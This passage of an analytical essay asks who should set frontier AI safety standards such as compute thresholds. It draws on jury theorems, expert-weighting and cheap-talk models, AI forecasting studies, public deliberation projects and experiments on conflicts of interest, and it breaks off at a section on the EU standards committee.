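The oldest of these models dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied how likely a group is to choose correctly by majority between two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives his conditions. Every voter has the same probability p of being right, p is above one half, and the votes are independent, so that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of

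C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. This probability rises with n and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. The votes behave like tosses of a coin slightly weighted towards the truth, and the weighting shows over many tosses. It also works in reverse: if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

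Suppose a committee has to choose between a strict threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and a lax one of 10²⁶, and one of them is correct. If nine members are each independently right 70% of the time, their majority is right 90.1% of the time. A single expert who is right 90% of the time does no better. So if there are enough fairly good judges, people who favour equal voice can answer the claim that the best judge should decide.

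Independence is the condition most likely to fail. A secret ballot stops members from copying each other, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anything that influences several voters at once also correlates their votes. If all nine members rely on one developer's test report and the report is misleading, most of them will probably be wrong. In a newer version of the theorem that allows for this, larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their reliability levels off at roughly the probability that the shared evidence points the right way. If such reports are misleading one time in ten, a committee of a thousand will still be wrong about one time in ten. Adding members can help the committee interpret the report, but correcting it requires another test.

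The theorem also assumes that everyone is equally competent. If competence varies, adding a weaker member lowers the group's average competence but makes individual mistakes easier to outvote, and either effect can be larger.

### How much extra weight competence earns

Consider a committee with one engineer who is right 90% of the time and four other members who are each right 60% of the time. With equal votes, the majority is right about 79% of the time, so the committee would do better to let the engineer decide alone. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, worked out the best rule for such groups. Each member's vote should have a weight proportional to

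w = log(p / (1 − p))

To see why, suppose that the two thresholds are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. The engineer votes for the strict one nine times as often when it is correct as when it isn't, so her vote for it moves the odds from even to 9 to 1. A vote from one of the others multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the votes are independent, these factors multiply. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the committee can weight each vote by the logarithm of its factor, add up the weights for each threshold and choose the one with the larger total.

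In natural logarithms, the engineer's weight is 2.20 and each other member's is 0.41. The other four have a combined weight of 1.62 and can't outvote her, so she decides every case and the committee is right 90% of the time. It would take six such members, all in agreement, to overrule her.

Under optimal weights, less competent members often still affect the result. Shapley and Grofman consider a group in which two members are each right 90% of the time and three are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less than either expert alone, but the optimally weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. In the weighted vote, the two experts decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they disagree. In a group of three who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the best member should decide alone. If the weakest member improves to 65%, equal votes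 become the best rule. A member's weight depends only on her own competence, but her power also depends on the competence of the others. The case for letting the engineer decide is therefore weaker if the committee can train its other members.

The committee doesn't need to know exactly how often the engineer is right. With four colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, letting her decide beats equal votes if she is right more than about 73% of the time. If she had no stake in the outcome, a rough judgement that she is much better than the others would be enough.

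The rule also assumes that the two possible mistakes are equally bad. If they aren't, Shapley and Grofman note, the group should keep the weights but require more than a bare majority for one of the options. If wrongly choosing the lax threshold is ten times as bad as wrongly choosing the strict one, the committee should choose the lax threshold only if the odds in its favour are better than 10 to 1. The engineer's vote produces odds of 9 to 1, which isn't enough, even though she is honest and usually right. Whether the factor should be ten is a value judgement of the kind Rudner described.

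Finally, Nitzan and Paroush assume people with "identical objectives", such as the heads of production, marketing and personnel in one firm. A standards committee that includes developers' employees probably doesn't meet that condition.

### When the experts share an interest

Suppose that in 20% of cases the engineer votes for the lax threshold whatever the evidence, because it suits her employer, and that in the other 80% she is as accurate as before. When the strict threshold is correct, she is now right 72% of the time, and the five-member committee does about equally well whether it defers to her or gives everyone one vote. When the lax threshold is correct, she is right 92% of the time, because her employer's interest then favours the correct answer. If each threshold is correct equally often, the committee is right 82% of the time when it defers to her and 76% when everyone has one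 vote. Her judgement is therefore still useful despite this much partiality, but the whole advantage of deferring to her comes from cases where the lax threshold is correct.

Adding more developers helps less than it seems. Three independent experts at 0.9 would be right 97.2% of the time by majority. If a shared interest makes all three vote for the lax threshold in the same 20% of cases, then when the strict threshold is correct they are right only 77.8% of the time, and even a hundred such experts could not exceed 80%. The nine disinterested members at 0.7 are right 90.1% of the time whichever threshold is correct, although each of them knows much less. This is a numerical example of the demographic objection, with the shared interest as the experts' common bias.

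The same assumptions show how to read a developer's vote. One developer votes for the strict threshold 72% of the time when it is correct and 8% of the time when it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 9. She votes for the lax threshold 92% of the time when it is correct and 28% of the time when it isn't, a ratio of only about 3.3. A vote against interest therefore deserves as much weight as a vote from a completely disinterested expert, and a vote in line with interest deserves less. With three developers the difference is much larger:

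| How three developers vote | Odds if they are independent | Odds if a shared interest decides 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| All for strict | 729 to 1 for strict | 729 to 1 for strict |
| Two for strict, one for lax | 9 to 1 for strict | 9 to 1 for strict |
| One for strict, two for lax | 9 to 1 for lax | 9 to 1 for lax |
| All for lax | 729 to 1 for lax | 3.9 to 1 for lax |

A unanimous vote by the three developers for the lax threshold is weaker evidence than a two-to-one vote for it, because a dissent shows that their shared interest did not decide the votes. Two outsiders who are each right with probability 0.7 and both favour the strict threshold produce odds of 5.4 to 1 for it, and should prevail over three unanimous developers. Shapley and Grofman describe a more extreme case, in which one of three voters is certain to be wrong but nobody knows which. If all three agree, they must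 be wrong. For less extreme cases, they suggest treating people who tend to err together as one bloc, with a single weight that reflects how often the bloc is right.

In this model, the committee does better to include developers if it knows how partial they are. If it pooled the three developers with the nine outsiders and discounted the developers' votes correctly, it would be right about 95% of the time, compared with 90.1% for the outsiders alone. But if it mistook the developers for independent experts and gave them the usual weights, it would be right only 80% of the time when the strict threshold is correct and 89% of the time overall, which is worse than the outsiders alone.

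That is harder in practice because a developer's vote for the strict threshold isn't always against its own interest. A large developer may welcome a rule that costs its smaller rivals more. Developers can also cast strict votes on minor points to build a reputation for independence, if they know that the chair gives such votes extra credit.

Experts can also make the same mistakes without any conflict of interest, because they trained in the same places or use the same methods. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* reproduces a formula from earlier work for the number of independent experts that J correlated ones are worth:

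J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. With a correlation of 0.5, twelve experts are worth fewer than two independent ones, and no number of additional experts will bring the total to more than two. This affects large committees most. According to *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, the most accurate type of forecaster should be in the majority in a small group, while in a large group the type whose members' errors are least alike should dominate. A panel of four might reasonably consist mostly of people who have trained frontier models. A working group of sixty needs more people from elsewhere, even if each of them is a worse judge.

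### The diversity theorem and its critics

In the jury models, each member casts yes or no votes. But much of a drafting group's work is improving a text, where one person's suggestion gives another something to build on. Hong and Page (2004) modelled this kind of work in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, and Landemore relies on their result to argue for including everyone.

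*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) reproduces an earlier computer simulation that places 2,000 points in a ring and gives each a random height, with higher points standing for better solutions. A problem solver is a list of three step lengths between 1 and 12, such as 5, 12 and 4. This solver checks the point five places ahead and moves there if it is higher, then does the same with twelve and four, repeating the list until no step leads to a higher point. In a team, each solver starts where the last one stopped. Teams of nine random solvers did better than teams of the nine individually best ones in 97.6% of 1,000 runs, although the average gap was small (94.8 against 92.5 on a scale of 100). The best solvers for a given ring tend to have similar lists, so they get stuck in the same places.

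*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega 2023) illustrates the mechanism with a small example that can be worked by hand. Its four states can be read as drafts a, b, c and d of a standard, with values 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. An engineer can turn a into b, and c into d. A hospital official can only turn b into c, and a second engineer can only turn a into b. Averaged over the four possible starting drafts, the first engineer reaches 0.75 alone, and the other two reach 0.69 each. But she gets stuck at b, as would a hundred copies of her. Adding the second engineer doesn't help, while adding the hospital official lets her reach d from any starting draft. The official and the second engineer together average 0.81, which is also better than the first engineer alone.

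Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which Page called "Diversity Trumps Ability". The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. It assumes that every solver working alone sometimes fails, and that for any imperfect solution somebody in the pool can find an improvement. The second assumption needs a further condition that the original paper left out. It follows almost immediately that the whole pool together always succeeds, while copies of the best solver sometimes fail. The theorem compares teams of these two kinds, but no employer or standards body chooses between such teams. In Thompson's illustration with six solvers, one team is fifty random draws from the six, which almost certainly include all of them, and the other is the best fifty out of 10,000 draws, which are almost certainly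 fifty copies of the same solver.

Thompson also objected to the simulation. When she chose teams to be as diverse as possible by the original paper's measure, they did worse than typical random teams, so she credited the result to randomness rather than diversity. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, replied that her criticisms were "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, though he thought her point about randomness valuable. Grim and colleagues tested that point with teams that covered as many different step lengths as possible, and these beat the random teams. It seems that variety helps in the simulation and that the original measure captured it badly.

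The same researchers found a more serious limit. When all heights are random, a solver that does well on one ring is no more likely than any other to do well on the next, so the "best" solvers are lucky rather than expert. Grim and colleagues then made neighbouring points similar in height, so that skill carried over from one problem to another. Teams of the best solvers did slightly better than random teams once the heights passed a fairly low level of smoothness. Random teams did better again when solvers could use a wider range of step lengths. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

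The small example with four drafts is probably more useful to a committee than the theorem. An extra member is valuable if she can improve drafts that the others can't, and a second engineer from a similar company often can't do that. This supports choosing members for what they add, rather than choosing them at random or including everybody.

It also depends on the first assumption Romaniega lists, that all the problem solvers agree about which solutions are better. If the engineer ranks 10²⁶ above 10²⁵ and the consumer representative ranks them the other way, each will undo the other's change and consider the draft improved. Nothing then ensures that the relay stops, or that it stops at a good solution.

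### Advice that nobody can check

If experts' votes are so hard to weigh, a regulator could take away their votes and ask only for their advice. Estlund's point that a committee can listen to people without giving them votes seems to favour this. But a developer that knows how the regulator will use its advice may withhold some information.

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Their model concerns "cheap talk", meaning statements that take no money or effort to make and that nobody can check. In its standard example, the best decision lies between 0 and 1, and the regulator considers every value equally likely. The developer knows the best value but wants the outcome to be 0.1 higher. Each side's dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the distance between the outcome and the one it wants.

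If thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP are placed on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1, an increase of 0.1 multiplies the threshold by about 1.6, so the developer and the regulator are not far apart. The developer still can't credibly recommend an exact threshold. If the regulator believed the number, the developer would add 0.1 to it, and if the regulator subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the developer would add more.

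The developer can credibly say only whether the best value is below or above 0.3. The regulator then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A developer that knows the best value is exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between the two messages. If the best value is lower, it prefers 0.15, and if higher, 0.65, so it tells the truth. If it had three messages to choose from, it would sometimes gain by using the wrong one. In FLOP, the dividing line is at about 4 × 10²⁴. Because their aims differ slightly, the developer's precise knowledge only helps the regulator choose between two thresholds a factor of ten apart, 2 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵.

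This is an argument for letting the developer decide. Without advice, the regulator would choose 0.5 and have an average squared error of 0.083. The two-message advice reduces this to 0.031. If the developer set the threshold, the threshold would always be 0.1 too high, but the average squared error would be only 0.010. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows more generally that someone who is uncertain enough does better by delegating the decision to an informed person with somewhat different aims than by asking for that person's advice.

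Delegation stops being worthwhile when the aims are further apart. If the developer wants the threshold 0.3 higher, about four times as many FLOP, delegation produces an error of 0.090, and the regulator would do better to set 0.5 without asking anyone. The calculation also treats thresholds that are too high or too low by the same amount as equally bad, so a regulator that fears an accident more than an unnecessary test would delegate less readily. As a compromise, the regulator can set a ceiling and let the developer choose any threshold up to it. With the original difference of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.9, the error falls slightly further, to 0.009. To choose the right arrangement, the regulator has to know roughly how far apart the aims are, and a developer has good reason to understate this.

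### Checkable evidence and opposed advisers

Many of a developer's claims don't have to be cheap talk, because an outsider can examine a training log or repeat a capability test. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts considered this kind of advice in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), where advisers can withhold evidence but can't fake it.

If a developer wants the highest possible threshold, its unchecked advice is worthless, because it would recommend the same value whatever it knew. The regulator can learn more if the developer must either prove the best value or stay silent. If the regulator responded to silence with 0.5, every developer with evidence for more than 0.5 would produce it. Only developers with evidence for less would then stay silent, so the regulator should respond to silence with 0.25. Developers with evidence for anything above 0.25 would then produce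 it, and the process would continue until silence meant that the best value was zero. A sufficiently suspicious regulator therefore learns the best value even from a developer whose aims are completely different from its own.

The regulator has to know which outcome the developer wants and what evidence the developer has. If a capability test may never have been run, a developer that reports no result may have none, and a developer with a bad result can pretend to be in that position. It could also avoid running the test. So a rule that requires developers to run specified tests and keep records may improve their advice more than any change in who sits on the committee. Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition between advisers can partly make up for a regulator's lack of this knowledge, but generally only if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

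Vijay Krishna and John Morgan reached a similar result for cheap talk in *A Model of Expertise* (2001). Their decision maker consults two perfectly informed experts one after the other. Consulting the second never helps if both want to push the decision in the same direction, but consulting both always helps if they want to push it in opposite directions. In that case, with a chance for rebuttal, the decision maker may learn everything the experts know. On this model, a regulator that has heard from one developer who wants a higher threshold would gain nothing from a second who wants the same, but would gain from an equally well-informed expert who wants a lower one. A consumer organisation that has never seen a frontier developer's test results would need access to them before it could serve as that expert.

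Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explain in *Advocates* (1999) why a regulator can do better with two opposing advocates than with one neutral investigator when finding evidence takes effort and rewards depend on the decision. For example, evidence of danger might lead the regulator to lower a threshold, evidence of safety might lead it to raise the threshold, and both together might leave it unchanged. A single investigator who has found evidence of danger then has no reason to look for evidence of safety, because finding it would lead to the same decision as if she had done nothing. Two advocates, each rewarded when the decision goes their way, both have a reason to search.

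Advocates may hide whatever hurts their case, so this arrangement also works better when the other side can check their claims. It needs a reasonable balance of resources too. Developers already have a strong financial reason to look for evidence that a higher threshold is safe, and they own the models. Unless somebody pays for a search on the public's behalf, the regulator will hear only from the developers' side.

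### What the models take for granted

The voting models assume that one option is correct whatever the committee decides, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls their central philosophical commitment. This assumption holds for some of a committee's questions, such as how many FLOP a training run used. It holds for the choice of a threshold only after somebody has decided how bad an accident would be. An engineer's competence may be 0.9 when judged by her employer's valuation of an accident but far below one half when judged by the public's, and the formula would then give her vote a negative weight. The advice models have the same gap, since they assume the regulator already knows what it wants.

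Even on factual questions, somebody has to measure p. Shapley and Grofman suggest using a person's record of past predictions or, if there is none, having the experts rate each other and combining the ratings. Ratings could work where raters are independent, but in frontier AI they would have the same weakness as an examination, because many qualified raters work for developers.

A record of past predictions would be better, but it accumulates slowly. A committee would need about two dozen of an expert's past votes, all on questions where the strict answer later proved correct, to tell with reasonable confidence whether she is right 90% of the time or her employer's interest has reduced this to 72%. No committee sets compute thresholds that often, and it may take years to notice that a threshold was too lax. Researchers can build such a record much faster by asking experts many questions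 whose answers are already known or soon will be.

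## Experiments on expert judgement, public deliberation and conflicts of interest

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has been collecting such a record on AI since 2022. Other researchers have briefed members of the public on AI and asked them to make choices. Some have given people a stake in a judgement and measured how much their judgement changed. These studies are relevant to the engineer's competence, the people who might outvote her, and how much her salary might influence her.

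### Do AI experts judge AI better than other people?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity. Some were specialists in a field such as AI or nuclear weapons. The others were superforecasters, people who had been among the most accurate in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups' forecasts on those questions.

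AI specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, the specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI systems later achieved, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a result to which the specialists had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%.

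So the specialists did better on AI, although four results from one fast-moving field are weak evidence. On the climate questions, specialists again expected more progress than superforecasters did, but this time it didn't come. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Specialists may tend to expect a lot from technology in their own field, and the AI specialists may have done better because AI happened to advance quickly.

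Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, which fits the jury theorem's case for pooling many fairly good judges.

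Accuracy on these short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about the long-run threat from AI, and that four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, barely changed either group's estimates. A committee deciding whose estimate of a catastrophe to trust would therefore learn little from anyone's forecasting record on benchmarks.

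Since June 2025 the Institute has put monthly questions to a larger panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. The Institute compares them with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Some questions concern "time horizons", which the research organisation METR uses to measure AI systems. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task would take a human expert.

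The table gives forecasts from two surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between April and June 2026. The first three rows come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and the last from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The figures are medians, except in the third row, which gives averages among people who had also answered in 2025.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
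|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which the 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale (8 is comparable to electricity, 9 to agriculture) | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

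Experts and superforecasters give similar answers to most of these questions, while the public's answers are noticeably different. The last row is relevant to the compute threshold because the public thought a serious accident much less likely than the experts did. A committee that followed opinion polls might therefore choose a laxer threshold than one that followed this panel. But most of the panel doesn't work for a frontier developer, and a committee that gives weight to expertise may get a rather different group of experts.

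AI progress has already exceeded some of the panel's forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* takes this as a sign that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A reader replied that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

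Other results support the Institute, however. While the spring 2026 survey was still open, METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was above the public's forecast for the end of the year and close to the experts'. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert expected AI systems to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and the median member of the public expected 50%. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims a score of 98% on the benchmark's hardest section.

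That comparison is inexact because the forecast was about the easier sections, and a June 2026 revision dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* also discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of it. Even so, the forecast of 75% by 2030 now looks far too low.

The median expert's underestimate of AI progress matters more because experts also think faster progress is more dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them how likely it is that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median answer was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. If experts expect too little progress, their own forecasts imply that they probably underestimate the risk too. However, AI can score highly on benchmarks and still be some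 way from the Institute's "rapid" scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

The panel provides much less evidence on whether working for a developer affects judgement. The different kinds of expert made similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. But only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, according to *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute's announcement of the panel, so a moderate bias among them could easily go unnoticed in the industry group's results. A survey answer also does their employers no harm.

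The Institute also corrected one of its main results. It first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but it had asked them what share of the panel would choose the "rapid" description in 2030. Someone almost certain that 23% of the panel will choose it gives the same answer as someone only guessing. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that many respondents probably also misunderstood the question. A committee that polled specialists on where to set a threshold could make similar mistakes.

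Even an excellent forecaster may be poor at setting rules. To choose between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, the committee has to compare what would happen under each threshold. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional ones of this kind, and reports that when the Institute tested AI forecasting systems, they did significantly worse on conditional questions. A person's accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't show whether they have the same weakness. The committee also has to decide how much weight to give an accident, and nobody can score that judgement against later events.

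If people were chosen to draft rules for their forecasting accuracy, the engineer would have little advantage over a superforecaster, and perhaps little over an AI agent. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes that the Institute now considers AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. The engineer is useful in other ways, such as noticing what a definition of training compute leaves out, but the forecasting studies don't test that kind of knowledge.

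### Can lay people handle technical questions about AI?

A mini-public is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Organisers mostly give them questions of value. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (2026) explains that members first learn about the subject and question experts, and concedes that nobody can completely separate values from technical matters. The Foundation, which promotes these processes, claims that they have a good record in highly technical fields, but it cites a British public programme as support and gives no figures.

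Van der Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, describe two citizens' juries held in Britain in 2019 that came fairly close to testing public deliberation on a technical question. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to reflect the wider population, who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and deliberating. They had to choose between more accurate AI systems and ones that could better explain their decisions. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors to patients, the jurors preferred accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice, they gave explanations at least as much weight. The UK's data protection regulator, which had helped to set up the juries, drew on them in its guidance on explaining AI decisions.

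People with no technical background produced this answer in a week, and it is more careful than a general preference for accuracy or for explanations. But the jurors had to accept the organisers' framing of the choice. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and explanation, because a model simple enough to understand can be just as accurate. Jurors could hardly have discovered this themselves. Similarly, a jury might choose sensibly between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP and never learn that it could have asked for a different measure.

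Governments can also consult a mini-public too late. Belgium recruited 60 people by lottery for a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the EU. The members deliberated over three weekends and gave their recommendations to the government. EU negotiators had already reached political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could affect only later decisions.

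AI companies have paid for some of the larger public deliberations. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll, which measures opinions before and after discussion, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants received briefing materials, talked in small groups and questioned experts. After deliberating, most accepted chatbots that use past conversations or behave like humans, provided users know. Meta had a commercial interest in both issues and did not have to act on the results.

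In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained one model on the rules that attracted broad support and another on rules its own staff had written. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias. The participants' votes therefore had a measurable effect, which is not true of most consultations.

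Critics think that exercises like these don't affect the important decisions. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes a deliberative process of its own, points out that the public's rules affected only part of the model's training and that participants had to accept the rest of its development. It also cites rules such as "AI should be more convenient" as evidence that participants didn't know enough about the task, and blames the organisers for this. It makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, which funded ten teams in 2023 to test ways of collecting public preferences. OpenAI assumed in its call for proposals that AI ought to play a part in democracy, and the results were purely advisory.

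The complaint about agenda-setting seems fair for all three company projects. Participants could influence how a chatbot behaves, but nobody asked them how dangerous a model would have to be before outsiders tested it. On the scale that Ovadya and colleagues propose, the Meta and OpenAI exercises would be at the level where the public only informs the decision. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom the Odyssean Institute quotes, doubts that more participation is the answer, because it takes a lot of resources. He would rather make the existing administration more democratic. For standards, this might mean giving elected politicians a clearer say over acceptable risk and leaving the drafting group much as it is.

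Recent projects have mostly tried to involve more people. The state programme Engaged California used AI to analyse residents' contributions in its first consultation, on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, sees promise in such tools but warns that automated summaries tend to lose uncommon views. If 200 people out of 10,000 raise the same concern, a summary may merge it into a general category or leave it out. Large AI developers and a few civic technology firms also control most of the infrastructure. A committee that used a developer's model to summarise public comments on a compute threshold would give that developer another chance to affect the result.

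No mini-public on AI appears to have chosen a compute threshold. The British juries suggest that ordinary people could choose one if someone gave them estimates of the likely costs and harms at each level. Whoever prepared those estimates would have much of the influence over the choice, so the jury would need to hear from experts who disagree.

### Does a stake bend honest judgement?

An engineer can believe everything she tells the committee and still lean towards her employer's interest. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues tested for this kind of bias in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave 94 pairs of students the evidence from a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist injured in a road accident sought $100,000 from a driver. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before bargaining over a settlement, each student privately guessed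 what a judge who had seen the same evidence would award, and earned a bonus for a close guess.

Among students who learned their role before reading the evidence, those playing the motorcyclist guessed on average $18,555 more than those playing the driver. The gap was $6,936 among students who learned their role only after reading. When students knew their roles first, 28% of pairs failed to reach a settlement, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards.

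A biased guess could only lose the students money, so the stake seems to have changed how they read the evidence. This is a problem for standard-setting because an engineer typically learns about frontier models after a developer has hired her, and a committee can't change that order.

The same research group had more success when it asked students to first list the weaknesses of their own case. In an experiment with 49 pairs, the gap was $4,674 among students who did this, compared with $21,783 among those who prepared in the usual way. Telling students about the bias did not help, apparently because they expected only the other side to suffer from it. A committee could easily copy the successful remedy by asking everyone who proposes a threshold to write down the best reasons against it.

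In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) studied people in the position of an auditor, whose client pays for a judgement that is supposed to be independent. Participants valued a company on behalf of either its buyer or its seller. They gave a public valuation, then a private one that they were paid to make accurate. Even the private valuations leaned towards the client, which suggests that participants believed their own biased figures.

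Professionals show the effect as well. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) report that 139 practising auditors judging five ambiguous cases were on average 30% more likely to approve a company's accounts if they imagined that the company had hired them. But the auditors were only imagining a client. In a real audit, the risk of lawsuits and damage to their reputations might restrain them, while the fees they could lose might make the bias worse.

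Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, with a difference of up to 0.85 standard deviations. The gap was larger on a test that required more personal judgement than on one that mostly counted facts such as previous convictions.

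This resembles the engineer's situation more closely than the students' lawsuit, because trained people applied a professional method to real files for a client they believed in. If the pattern carries over, her employer's interest should affect her little when she counts the FLOP in a training run and more when she judges whether a model's partly correct instructions for making a weapon amount to a dangerous capability. A committee could therefore reduce bias by writing scoring rules that leave evaluators less discretion, although the people writing those rules would need discretion themselves.

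Many organisations deal with conflicts of interest by making people disclose them. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found a problem with this. In the experiment, one group of students guessed the value of coins in a jar after seeing it briefly from a distance. Another group, who could examine the jar closely, advised them. The researchers paid some advisers when the students they advised guessed accurately and others when those students guessed high. They told some of the students whose advisers were paid for high guesses about this incentive.

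Advisers with a reason to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know this, and about $24 when they did. The guessers discounted the advice more after disclosure, but not by enough, so their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18. These guessers earned less than those who didn't know about the conflict, while their advisers earned more. The researchers suggest that some advisers exaggerated because they expected the discount, and that others felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning.

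Later studies do not always find this effect. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that disclosing an adviser's interests neither hurt nor helped. Sah (2019) found that disclosure could make advice less biased where it reminded advisers of a professional duty to put their clients first. The coin experiment also left out some protections that a committee has. Members meet repeatedly, other engineers can check a claim, and someone who exaggerates may lose credibility. The experiment does not show that developers' staff should keep quiet about their employers. But the committee may be no better protected than before if the chair reads out everyone's affiliation and then treats the engineer's estimate as usual.

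The experiments on self-serving bias have limits too. The bargaining studies used fairly small groups of students and small payments, and their predictions were not registered in advance, as is now common practice. None of the figures can simply go into a formula for weighting votes. For example, a committee can't work out from a 30% difference in approving accounts how often a developer's interest will decide its engineer's vote.

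No published experiment seems to have tested how frontier developers' staff draft safety rules. Researchers could adapt the forensic study by hiring qualified people who don't currently work for a developer, telling half that a developer was paying them and half that a public safety institute was, and asking everyone to set a threshold from the same test results. This would measure how the client affects their judgement, but not the effects of spending years inside a company, owning its shares or having chosen to work there.

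## Who drafted the European AI standards and code: participation records and interviews

Without such an experiment, the best evidence on how developers' staff affect safety rules comes from groups that have already written some. In the EU, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) writes the AI Act's harmonised standards, and a panel of outside experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice after hearing from developers and others. In both cases there is more evidence about who took part than about who influenced the text. To show that a company influenced a text, we would need to know what it wanted, whether the text changed in that direction, and whether it would have changed anyway.

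### Counting the members of the European committee

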